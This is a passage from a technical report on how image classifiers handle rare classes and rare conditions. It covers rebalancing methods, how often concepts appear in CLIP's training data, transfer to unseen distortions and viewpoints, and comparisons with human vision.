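where *b* is a setting between 0 and 1. This is the sum 1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹, so the first image counts fully and each later one counts *b* times as much as the one before, on the reasoning that photographs of one class increasingly repeat each other. With *b* = 0.999, ten images count as almost ten, but a million count as only 1,000.

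Logit adjustment leaves the weights alone and changes the scores. A classifier gives each class *y* a score *z*, or logit, and picks the highest. The adjusted score is

z′ = z − log p(y),

where p(y) is the share of class *y* in the training data. Alexandridis, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Image Frequency for Long-tailed Image Recognition*, derive the formula from Bayes' theorem. The probability a model learns for a class is proportional to how well the image fits the class times how common the class was in training. Dividing by the second factor leaves only the fit, and dividing a probability means subtracting a logarithm from the score. The derivation assumes that each class looks the same in use as it did in training.

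An invented example shows what these methods can do. A classifier has to tell dogs from kangaroos by a single measurement, how upright the animal stands. The values form bell curves around 0 for dogs and 2 for kangaroos, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the curves overlap. The training data contain 990 dogs and 10 kangaroos. Training means choosing a cut-off above which the classifier answers "kangaroo".

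| Method | Cut-off | Kangaroos missed | Dogs mistaken for kangaroos | Errors per 1,000 animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Class-balanced weights, *b* = 0.999 | 1.2 | 22% | 11% | 111 |
| Logit adjustment | 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 159 |
| Logit adjustment and a better measurement | 2.0 | 2% | 2% | 23 |

The first three rows use the same two curves and move only the cut-off, so correctly identifying more kangaroos means mistaking more dogs for kangaroos. On a test with equal numbers of both animals, as in most long-tail benchmarks, logit adjustment raises accuracy from 55% to 84%. On animals in their original proportions, it makes about 16 times as many errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a kangaroo than to mistake a dog for one. The last row has fewer errors of both kinds than logit adjustment alone. It assumes that the network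 has learned an additional cue, such as the shape of the tail, that moves the curves twice as far apart.

Rebalancing neither supplies such a cue nor corrects a misleading sample. If all ten kangaroos in the data are standing, weighting those images more heavily gives the classifier no evidence about kangaroos lying down. *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (Ma, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that when the few examples of a rare class do not represent it well, no adjustment of sampling or losses lets a model learn what lies outside them.

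Logit adjustment can also cause false detections in object detectors, which score many regions of each image, most of them containing only background. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, it adds 4.6 to the score, which can turn a strongly negative score for a patch of empty road into a positive one. Alexandridis and colleagues found that such additive methods improved detection of rare classes but produced many false detections. Their own method multiplies the score instead, so a negative score stays negative.

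### Accuracy already latent in a trained network

A network may still have learned more about rare classes than its answers show. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more. Most layers of a classifier turn the image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the final layer compares that list with a template for each class. Terven and colleagues first trained whole networks with Balanced Softmax, a method closely related to logit adjustment that corrects for class shares during training. They then froze all but the final layer and retrained that layer on batches that sampled all classes equally often.

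On ImageNet-LT, a deliberately unbalanced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 45.1% on rare classes but fell from 63.6% to 54.5% on common classes. Overall accuracy fell from 51.0% to 49.4%. On Places-LT, a set of scenes, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 28.4% on rare classes and fell from 36.8% to 26.2% on common ones, with a small gain overall. Since the representation did not change, it must already have contained the information needed for the gains of seven to ten points on rare classes.

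A network trained in the usual way scored 22.4% on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT, about half the score of a rebalanced network trained on the same images. A company that sees a low score on a rare class could therefore retrain the final layer before paying for new photographs. Retraining that layer took 7–9% of the original training time on the two large benchmarks.

The networks still got more than half of the rare-class images wrong afterwards. Terven and colleagues also added synthetic points to the representation to try to sharpen the boundaries of rare classes. On a smaller benchmark, this lowered rare-class accuracy from 25.1% to 20.7%. The points tended to lie close to common classes. The experiments used one older family of networks, so they do not show how much untapped accuracy there is in models with web-scale pretraining.

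### Web-scale models and the frequency of concepts

Van Horn and Perona pretrained their network on ImageNet before training it on eBird photographs, so a lack of pretraining does not explain why its accuracy depended on the number of images per species. But pretraining has since grown from labelled collections to hundreds of millions of captioned images. The best-known result is CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. Vision-language models learn from images and text together. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers and learns to place each image near its own caption. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for every possible class, such as "a photo of a night snake", and the model picks the caption nearest to the photograph.

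Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because the user supplies no labelled examples. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that an open version of CLIP, pretrained on 400 million captioned images, scores 63.8% zero-shot on a test of 200 bird species. The 2017 network, choosing among 1,000 species, needed between 10 and 100 labelled photographs of each to do as well. The two tests differ, but pretraining has clearly reduced the need for labelled examples. This leaves open how often the birds appeared in the pretraining data.

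Parashar and colleagues counted the images of each class in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They used one language model to list synonyms of each class name, searched the captions for them, and used a second language model to discard false matches such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". On ImageNet, the model trained on that collection scored 55.2% on the rarest fifth of the classes and 64.8% on the rest. With the larger LAION-2B collection, the scores were 61.0% and 68.0%, so more data of the same kind narrowed the gap from 9.6 points to 7.0. Accuracy was far lower on some individual classes. For example, OpenAI's CLIP recognised fewer than 10% of night snakes.

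Deliberately collecting images of rare concepts did not remove the long tail. MetaCLIP, another model of this type, was trained on up to 20,000 images for each of 500,000 search phrases. Parashar and colleagues found that over half the phrases, including "poke bonnet", had fewer than 50 images, probably because few exist on the web.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues made the largest study of this relation in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets appeared in five pretraining datasets of 3 million to 400 million images. They counted an image only when both its caption and an automatic image tagger indicated the concept. For almost all of the 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators they examined, performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, so each tenfold increase in a concept's images added the same number of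 points.

The table gives average classification accuracy, in per cent, for one network design (ViT-B-16) and four pretraining collections.

| Pretraining data | No images counted | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

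Between the second column of figures and the last, accuracy rises by about 10.5 points per tenfold increase in images with CC-12M and by 6.2 with LAION-400M. At the LAION-400M rate, gaining ten points takes about 41 times as many images (10^(10/6.2)). A concept with 30 images in LAION-400M starts at roughly 57% accuracy. At that rate, it would reach 67% with 1,200 images, 77% with 50,000 and 87% with 2 million. The last figure is well beyond the table's range and is only an illustration, but it shows why Udandarao and colleagues say that linear improvement needs exponentially more data.

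A second crawl of the web would probably leave the same gaps. Concept counts in the different collections correlated at between 0.63 and 0.97, although their makers had gathered and filtered them differently, and over two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from all of them. Udandarao and colleagues collected new photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and tested 40 models. OpenAI's ViT-B-16 model scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 37.9% on the rare concepts. The model that did best on the rare concepts scored 71.9% on them and 83.4% on ImageNet. Larger models generally had a smaller difference between the two scores.

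### What the slope leaves open

The first column of figures is more encouraging than the paper's title. Accuracy on concepts with no counted images was 4.3% with CC-3M and 51.8% with LAION-400M, where it was almost the same as for concepts with one to ten images. More pretraining data had raised accuracy by over 47 points on concepts that apparently weren't in it, which looks like very wide transfer.

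Some of the 47 points may come from miscounting. Udandarao and colleagues set their image tagger to avoid false matches, even though this meant missing some true ones, and they left zero counts out of their main results because such counts are unreliable. A collection of 400 million images can contain more uncounted examples than one of 3 million. The concepts with no counted images also differ between collections. The share of the 47 points that comes from transfer is therefore unknown.

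Relying on captions adds errors to the counts. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) points out that caption counts measure how often people mention a thing, not how often they describe it when it is in the picture. Someone who posts a photograph of a child in a dinosaur costume may write only "Halloween 2019". Udandarao and colleagues' combined count misses that photograph, even though the photograph may have taught the model something about costumes.

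Accuracy also depends on the class names. Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most common synonym, for example "ATM" for "cash machine". Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy on the rare classes rose from 52.5% to 56.9% with no change to the model. In the images that this corrected, the model could already recognise the object but had failed to match it to the original name. A pedestrian detector has a fixed set of labels and wouldn't have this problem, so the slopes may overstate how much a rare appearance reduces its accuracy.

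The slope also comes from comparing different concepts, and rare concepts differ from common ones in more than their number of images. Many of the 290 rarest are birds, snakes or aircraft models that closely resemble others, and people would confuse them too. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that accuracy dipped for some very common concepts because words such as "watch" and "bear" have several meanings. A common concept is also likely to resemble other common concepts, whose images may help the model recognize it. A developer therefore can't use the slope to predict how accuracy would change if she added 1,000 images of one concept and changed nothing else. She would have to train the model with and without them, as Van Horn and Perona did with birds.

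Researchers have run at least one intervention at web scale. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes DynamiCS, a method that shows a CLIP model images of rare concepts more often during pretraining. The model saw half as many images in total as a comparison model, yet it did better on rare concepts, with a negligible loss on common ones. This suggests that the relation between a concept's frequency and accuracy is partly causal. It also shows that the loss of accuracy on common classes that Terven and colleagues found is not inevitable. Some groups of classes did not fit the straight line, and even some frequent ones scored poorly.

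The accuracy gain from adding web data is also a poor guide to how much labelled edge cases would help. In the bird experiments, going from 10 to 100 labelled images per species raised accuracy by 38 points, while a tenfold increase in images of a concept in LAION-400M raised it by about 6. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, and the web-scale model started from a higher accuracy. But a carefully labelled photograph in a dataset built for one task probably improves a model more than one captioned picture among 400 million.

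### Rare conditions within a common class

Almost all of these measurements are by class or named concept, and the costumed pedestrian belongs to a very common class. Rebalancing by class can even make a model worse at recognizing such a person. With *b* = 0.999, class-balanced weighting treats a million pedestrians as 1,000, so each image of a class with only ten images weighs about 100 times as much as the image of the pedestrian in the dinosaur costume. To give costumes more weight, someone would first have to know that they were a problem and label them.

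Accuracy on a rare condition depends on how many training images show it and how much images of the same thing in other conditions help. The bird experiments give a rough comparison of the two. Adding 90 images of each species raised accuracy by 38 points. Adding a similar total number of images of 100 other species raised it by 5 points, or by 16 when the common species' names were excluded as possible answers. The 16-point gain may be the better guide for pedestrians, because ordinary pedestrians share a label with the person in the costume and don't compete for the answer, although the detector can still classify the person in the costume as background.

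The combination of familiar things matters as well as their separate counts. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures how often two concepts *a* and *b* appear together, compared with what chance would produce:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

Suppose that 1% of 400 million captions mention a pedestrian and 0.01% mention a flooded road. If the two were independent, 400 captions would mention both. If only four do, the PMI is log(1/100), or −4.6. PMI therefore measures how rare a pairing is, given how common each part is. In CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, accuracy correlated strongly with PMI, and the same held for larger models that answer questions about images using CLIP as their visual component. Collecting many images of pedestrians and many of floods may therefore not be enough if few show both. This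 is again a correlation, and it comes from CLIP and systems built on it, so it is still unclear how strong the effect is in the most capable models of 2026.

Variants of ImageNet test models on familiar classes in unfamiliar forms. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-Rendition contains art and other depictions, and ImageNet-Adversarial contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. Parashar and colleagues retrained the final layer of a CLIP-type model on 500 web images per class. Balancing the classes this way raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 3.0 points but did little for the rare conditions, adding 1.5 points on sketches, 1.0 on the difficult photographs and 0.4 on renditions.

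They also tested an earlier method that further trains the network on up to 10,000 web images per class. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points on ordinary photographs, 5.4 on sketches and 4.1 on renditions, but lowered it by 1.4 on the difficult photographs. Nobody had selected the web images for their style, so the larger gains on drawings could come from drawings among them or from better features in general.

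### Why CLIP copes with unfamiliar conditions

The same uncertainty underlies a longer dispute about CLIP, which loses far less accuracy on sketches and other variants than a classifier trained on ImageNet usually does. CLIP may have learned what objects look like in general, which would mean that broad training data can cover conditions nobody deliberately collected images of. But it may instead have seen millions of sketches during training, in which case its accuracy on them also depends on how often they appeared in the data.

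CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways, including its training procedure, its use of captions and its data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these differences one by one and concluded that the choice of training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. The size of the training set, the captions and the training procedure had little or no effect. Replacing ImageNet photographs with ones from YFCC, a collection from the photo site Flickr, changed robustness substantially. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the source of CLIP's robustness an open question.

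CLIP's robustness comes from its training data, but that leaves open which property of the data matters. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP does well because its training data contained near-copies of the test images. The researchers removed every training image that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own images do, then trained new models on the rest. The new models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy.

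Udandarao and colleagues used a related procedure, removing the 50 million images most similar to ImageNet's test photographs from a set of 200 million. The relation between frequency and accuracy remained, but accuracy was substantially lower. Both results can be right, because this pruning targeted ordinary ImageNet photographs, while the 2023 study tested whether models would remain robust to unusual conditions. Close matches may improve accuracy on a test without being the reason a model handles drawings well.

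Neither experiment removed every image of a visual condition from the training data. Even without the closest matches to the test sketches, the data may still contain many other sketches, from which a model could learn how drawn objects look. To test whether a model could recognize sketches without training on any drawings, researchers would have to remove every drawing and retrain it.

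## Experiments that train on some conditions and test on others

To find out whether learning one rare condition helps a model with others, researchers run *held-out* experiments, in which they remove a condition from the training data and then test the model on it. They have done this with distorted images, unusual viewpoints and new combinations of familiar things. Training on one condition usually improved performance on others only slightly, but in a few experiments the improvement was large.

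### The held-out design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether pictures of witches and skeletons help a detector find people in dinosaur costumes. She trains three copies of the detector. The first gets only ordinary pedestrians, the second also gets witches and skeletons, and the third gets ordinary pedestrians and dinosaurs. She then tests all three on new photographs of people in dinosaur costumes. If they find 10%, 25% and 85% of the people, the other costumes raised accuracy by 15 points, while training on dinosaurs raised it by 75. Dividing the first gain by the second gives a transfer ratio:

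(25 − 10) / (85 − 10) = 20%.

A ratio of 100% would mean that training on the other costumes helps the detector find dinosaur costumes as much as training on dinosaur costumes does. A ratio of zero would mean that it doesn't help, and a negative ratio would mean that it makes the detector worse at finding them. Few published experiments include all three models in exactly this form, so ratios calculated from them are rough.

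The test needs new objects as well as new pictures. A detector trained on pictures of one dinosaur costume from 40 angles may have learned to recognize only that costume. Researchers also have to be sure that the test condition is absent from the training data. This is hard to check in photographs from the web, so many experiments use images that a computer has altered or drawn.

### Distorted images

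Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, used photographs of 16 everyday categories, such as dogs, cars and chairs. They distorted the photographs with blur, low contrast, rotation and several other effects, including two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to the brightness of every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

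In one experiment, researchers trained nine copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, each on one version of a set of photographs. The copies trained on distorted images beat people at recognising images with the same distortion. On other distortions, this training helped slightly in a few cases and did harm in others. The copy trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing on uniform noise.

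Two further networks each trained on eight versions at once, leaving out only one of the two kinds of noise. They did well on all eight but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scores over 70%, so the transfer ratio is at most about 12%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that developers can't solve the problem by training on every distortion, because the possible distortions are unlimited. They contrasted this with human vision, giving the example that someone who has never stood in a shower of confetti can still recognise things at a carnival parade.

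Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that training on one kind of noise also improved accuracy on other kinds of corruption. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further (fine-tuned it) with Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve, added to half of the images. They tested it on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions to photographs at five strengths each. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Accuracy on the last three groups, which the network had not trained on, rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean photographs stayed at about 76%.

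Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. Geirhos and colleagues also turned the photographs grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. In Rusak's experiments, the strength of the noise mattered a good deal. Noise at one well-chosen strength did better than a mixture of five weaker strengths, which reached only 45.2% on the same three groups.

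The two results are closer than they look. Three of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise, and average accuracy on all 15 rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, so accuracy on the noise corruptions must have risen from about 27% to 59%. Training on noise therefore added about 32 points on noise and 5 points on the other corruptions, such as fog, snow and blur. The gain on the others was only about 15% as large, but it is still good for a change that requires no new photographs.

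Training a network on difficult images does not necessarily improve its performance on other kinds of difficult images. Ordinary adversarial training makes tiny changes to each image, calculated to cause errors. Rusak and colleagues found that a network trained this way scored 32.0% on corruptions other than noise, about ten points below a network with no special training.

### Similarity between training and test

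Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offered an explanation for such mixed results. *Augmentation* means altering training images at random, for example by shifting them or changing their colours. They hypothesised that an augmentation helps with a corruption if a trained network represents the two in similar ways, and they measured this similarity.

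1. Run an image through a trained network before and after an alteration, and subtract one representation from the other.
2. Average this difference over 100 images. The result is a list of numbers, *f*, that describes the alteration.
3. Compute the average list for the test corruption *c*, and find the training alteration *a* whose list lies closest to it:

d = minₐ ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖.

They then trained networks on small photographs with 512 different sets of augmentations, built from nine basic ones. The distance *d* predicted the error rate well for 12 of 15 corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6, but it worked poorly for a few, such as changes in brightness. Some augmentations overlaid shifted copies of an image, for example, which produced something like motion blur. Networks trained with them performed much better on real motion blur, which their training had not included.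 Training with colour changes did not have this benefit.

The formula uses the nearest alteration rather than the average one because a small share of similar images was enough to keep error low. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which inserts stray bright pixels. Error on impulse noise stayed low until the noise's share of the mixture was almost zero. This need not conflict with the earlier arithmetic, in which ten dinosaur costumes counted for little among a million pedestrians. Even 1% of a training run can supply thousands of different noisy pictures, while the costume examples are the same ten photographs throughout training.

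If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on a benchmark of dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built one by designing 30 new corruptions and choosing the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the strength of the corruptions so that an ordinary network had an error rate of about 58% on both benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points each training method reduced that rate by.

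| Training method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on dissimilar corruptions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in square patches (Patch Gaussian) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Photographs repainted in other styles (Stylized-ImageNet) | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Noise that a second network designs to confuse the first (ANT) | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment combined with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| Mixtures of common alterations (AugMix) | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
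| Automatically chosen alterations (AutoAugment) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |

Every method lost part of its advantage, and the broader ones generally kept more of it. ANT comes from the same paper by Rusak and colleagues as the Gaussian noise training, and there it had helped about as much with blur, weather and digital effects. Its improvement on the new benchmark comes almost entirely from one corruption, a kind of noise, on which error fell by 33 points. On the other nine, average error fell only from 56.5% to 55.9%, and on six the network did worse than an ordinary one.

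Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation. None of them did consistently worse on the dissimilar corruptions. One, pretrained on a large, loosely labelled collection of images, had error rates of 38.1% on the similar corruptions and 39.2% on the dissimilar ones, keeping over 90% of its advantage over the ordinary network. No other method in the table transferred as well, but this network was also larger, so the pretraining data may not explain all of its advantage.

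Augmentation is still the usual remedy. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as a dominant approach in work on corrupted images and says it consistently improves robustness. That is compatible with Mintun's results, since almost every method in the table helped at least a little with corruptions unlike its own augmentations.

### Familiar objects from unusual angles

A lorry on its side presents an outline that the training photographs may not contain, whereas noise and blur leave an object's outline unchanged. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, studied this with 30 detailed computer models of objects such as school buses, fire engines and traffic lights. An image classifier recognised the drawn objects in ordinary poses 83% of the time. They then drew each object three million times in random positions and under three levels of light. For the median object,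 the classifier was right about 3% of the time.

That figure overstates how often the classifier would fail on a road. The random positions include objects far away, very close or partly outside the picture, and Alcorn and colleagues call naming an object in an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task". But small changes also caused errors. Rotating an object about 8 degrees from a pose that the classifier got right could be enough. The researchers also collected real photographs that the classifier got wrong. It misclassified 98% of the drawings that reproduced those photographs with views unlike the ones in ImageNet.

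They then added 1,300 misclassified drawings of each object to the training data of AlexNet, an older network, and retrained it. On new random poses of the same 30 objects, the median error fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven held-out objects from the same classes, such as a second model of a school bus, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. This drop was about 11% as large as the drop on the trained objects.

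Training on some objects in a family left most errors on the others in place, even though the original failures had been common to whole families. In 83% of the poses that Alcorn and colleagues sampled, the original classifier misclassified all 15 of their four-wheeled vehicles. A developer might reasonably have attributed these failures to one cause, as Mobileye's Meteor tool is meant to do, and expected one fix to cover them.

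Alcorn and colleagues suggested why training on the added drawings had only a narrow benefit. They had put the drawings into 30 new classes, all against the same grey background, so the network could have used the grey to tell drawings from photographs. It could then have told the 30 objects apart by some detail of colour or texture without learning their shapes from every side. The researchers thought that many more objects might help, but they had no large collection of good 3D models to test this.

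Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, built a larger collection of 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 classes. They trained on nine objects in each class and tested on the tenth. For each object, they first trained a model to render it from any angle. They then searched for a varied set of viewpoints that fooled the classifier, so that it wouldn't learn just one bad angle. They trained the classifier on rendered images from those viewpoints, mixed with ordinary photographs, and continued the search against the improved classifier.

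The table gives accuracy on bad viewpoints for two networks, the second of a newer design.

| Added training images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Common viewpoints | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Random viewpoints | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Worst viewpoints found by search | 59.6% | 83.1% |

All the added drawings show the same training objects, so the differences between the last three rows come from the choice of viewpoint. Random angles helped much more than common ones, and angles chosen because the classifier failed on them helped most. This supports starting the collection loop by looking for failures instead of gathering more ordinary material. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed.

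These gains are several times larger than the 11-point gain in the earlier experiment. Ruan and colleagues used nine objects per class and Alcorn and colleagues used one, so the larger gains fit the guess that more objects would help. But Ruan's team also used better networks, a narrower range of positions and the ordinary class labels, so the number of objects can't be the whole explanation.

The same training helped much less on real photographs. ResNet-50 improved from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with uncommon viewpoints and poses. Accuracy on frames from real videos rose from 81.4% to 86.9% for cameras but only from 38.8% to 39.8% for chairs. Some of those pictures are probably hard for reasons other than viewpoint, which viewpoint training would not fix. A developer who tested only on new drawings would still have greatly overestimated the benefit.

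### Viewpoint training for a web-scale model

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *Omniview-Tuning* that CLIP does clearly worse on unusual viewpoints than on sketches and other two-dimensional variations. This is probably because people photograph most things from a few customary angles, so even a collection as large as CLIP's may show few other angles. The researchers assembled 4.6 million captioned images of about 95,000 objects, with some images rendered by computer and others taken from real videos. A vision-language model wrote the captions, but it also misidentified objects from odd angles, so the researchers had to tell it what each object was.

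The training makes CLIP's representations of the same object from different viewpoints more similar. It focuses on the viewpoints whose representations lie furthest from the rest, and it adjusts only a small set of added connections to preserve CLIP's existing abilities. Average accuracy on three viewpoint tests rose by 9 to 10 points, depending on the version of CLIP. Accuracy on the flat variations fell by 2.6 points for the smallest version and 0.2 for the largest.

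The 9 to 10 points may not all come from transfer. One of the three tests, ImageNet-V+, uses 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 classes. The training pictures include the 2023 collection, which also has 1,000 objects in 100 classes, so the model may have trained on some of the test objects. The same doubt applies to a 2023 result on ImageNet-V+, in which a viewpoint-trained network scored 75.5% and the best of 40 ordinary models scored 29.4%.

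### How people compare

People can transfer what they have learned to a much wider range of conditions. Geirhos and colleagues tested people on 12 kinds of distortion, in nearly 83,000 trials, and compared them with three networks trained only on ordinary photographs. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and other simple changes of colour, but people did better on everything else, by a wide margin for noise, blur and rotation. They had presumably never practised on most of these exact distortions, though everyday experience of rain, dusk and dirty windows may have helped. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) uses these trials to compare which categories people and networks mistake for which.

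In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same test. Each picture showed one of 51 objects, upright or rotated, on an empty background, with two names to choose from. With unlimited time, people chose correctly for 98.9% of the rotated objects. Guessing would give 50%, and the best of five networks trained only for vision scored 70.1%, even though four of the five made no errors on the upright objects.

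The researchers had picked almost half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. This could have biased the test against networks in general. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, the best vision network scored 82%, and people still scored close to 100%.

Most of the vision-language models in the test, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, also lost accuracy on rotated objects, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, about the same as people. None of these models is newer than 2024, and one already matched people, so the others' failures are weak evidence about what current models can do. The reason for Gemini's high score is unclear because Google has not published its training data in detail. The model may have seen many objects from many angles, or it may have learned something more general about shape.

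People needed time to recognize rotated objects well. When Ollikka and colleagues showed each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, people's accuracy on these objects fell close to that of the networks. With no time limit, people took about two seconds. The researchers think people use this time for some further mental process that the vision networks lack. If so, part of the gap comes from processing after the image arrives, and more training images might not be the only way to close it.

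Hurried people and networks also made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong on the same picture. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of pictures by chance, so only agreement above that level counts. By this measure, even people who had seen a picture for an instant resembled the networks little. A condition that people find easy may therefore be hard for a detector, and developers can't rely on their own eyes to guess which ones.

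### New combinations of familiar things

Whether a model learns the 50 individual values in the earlier street scene separately affects how many of their 9.8 million combinations it must see.

*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) tests networks on combinations of object category and viewpoint that are missing from their training data. For example, a network might train on cars from the front and buses from the side but never on buses from the front. The researchers vary how many of the other combinations the network trains on, in one case half of all combinations, and always test on the same missing ones.

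They also compared two designs for a system that names both the category and the viewpoint. The shared design uses the same layers for both jobs, while the separate design uses a network for each. The shared design helped on combinations that had appeared in training, but the separate one did significantly better on the missing combinations. Perhaps a shared network more easily ties a category to the viewpoints in which it has appeared. A company that chose its design by testing on familiar combinations would pick the worse one for unseen combinations.

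Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data, the variety of concepts and the share of combinations covered. They found that variety, not the sheer amount of data, drives generalisation to new combinations. As models trained on more of the possible combinations, they came to represent an image as a sum of parts, one for each concept. Uselis and colleagues proved that a model with this structure can handle every combination after seeing only a few.

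A small example shows why. Let *z* be a model's representation of an image, and suppose that it is the sum of a part for the object and a part for the pose:

z(object, pose) = a(object) + b(pose).

Then the model can deal with an overturned bus even if it has never seen one, because

z(bus, overturned) = z(bus, upright) + z(car, overturned) − z(car, upright).

With ten objects and ten poses, 19 well-chosen pairs out of 100 determine all the others. For the street scene with ten factors, 41 well-chosen combinations out of 9.8 million would be enough. The choice matters because if each object appears in only one pose, and no two objects share a pose, no number of pictures can separate the effect of the object from that of the pose.

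Diversity and quantity therefore have different effects. A few photographs of overturned cars let the model estimate *b*(overturned), which a million more photographs of upright buses and upright cars would leave unknown. Once the model has learned the parts, further photographs of the same pairs only make its estimates more precise. Similarly, in the bird experiments, extra photographs helped the remaining species more when those photographs covered more species.

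Real images are not exact sums. An overturned bus shows an underside that appears in no picture of an upright bus and looks only partly like the underside of a car. A yellow jacket is harder to see against a yellow excavator than against grey asphalt. In Koopman's example of the person with a hand on a stop sign, the meaning of the scene depends on the combination. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP and DINO, a model trained on images without captions, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that these models only partly have the additive structure. The share of combinations needed in training therefore depends on how much the objects and poses affect each other, and in the ten-by-ten example it could be anything from 19% to nearly all of them.

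*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports an experiment close to the one with sketches that is needed to resolve the dispute about CLIP. The researchers trained CLIP models on data that excluded either whole domains, meaning styles of image such as sketches or paintings, or only particular classes within a domain. They found that a model needs diverse domains in its training data to generalise in either case. Varied styles therefore seem to be necessary for CLIP's success with unfamiliar styles, but the finding does not show that they are sufficient.

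They found that a model trained on some classes in a given style could do worse on the remaining classes in that style than a model that had never seen the style. If all the sketches in the training data show cats and chairs, a model might learn that a sketch is probably a cat or a chair. Adding edge cases a few at a time could cause the same problem. If a developer's only costume photographs show children at night, adding them could make a detector worse at handling an adult in costume at noon.

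### Which training data transferred

The table puts the main before-and-after results together. Each test uses a condition or objects that the added training data left out.

| Added training data | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven distortions, plus ordinary photographs (Geirhos and colleagues) | A kind of noise | about 6% | 11–14% |
| Poses of 30 objects (Alcorn and colleagues) | Other objects in the same classes | 0.2% | 10.8% |
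| Gaussian noise (Rusak and colleagues) | Blur, weather and digital effects | 42.3% | 47.1% |
| Bad viewpoints of 900 objects (Ruan and colleagues, 2023) | Other drawn objects in the same classes | 9.0% | 59.6% |
| The same | Real photographs in ObjectNet | 35.9% | 37.4% |

Similarity between the training and test images explains more of the pattern than the number of added images does. Alcorn and colleagues added 39,000 drawings and got little transfer. The one large gain is on drawings made in the same way as the training drawings, of objects from the same classes, and most of it disappears on real photographs. Mintun's measurements support the same conclusion for distortions. But images that look similar to people may not be similar for a network. People see little difference between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise, yet a network that handled one very well failed on the other. A developer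 therefore can't tell by looking whether images of witch costumes are similar enough to images of dinosaurs to help.

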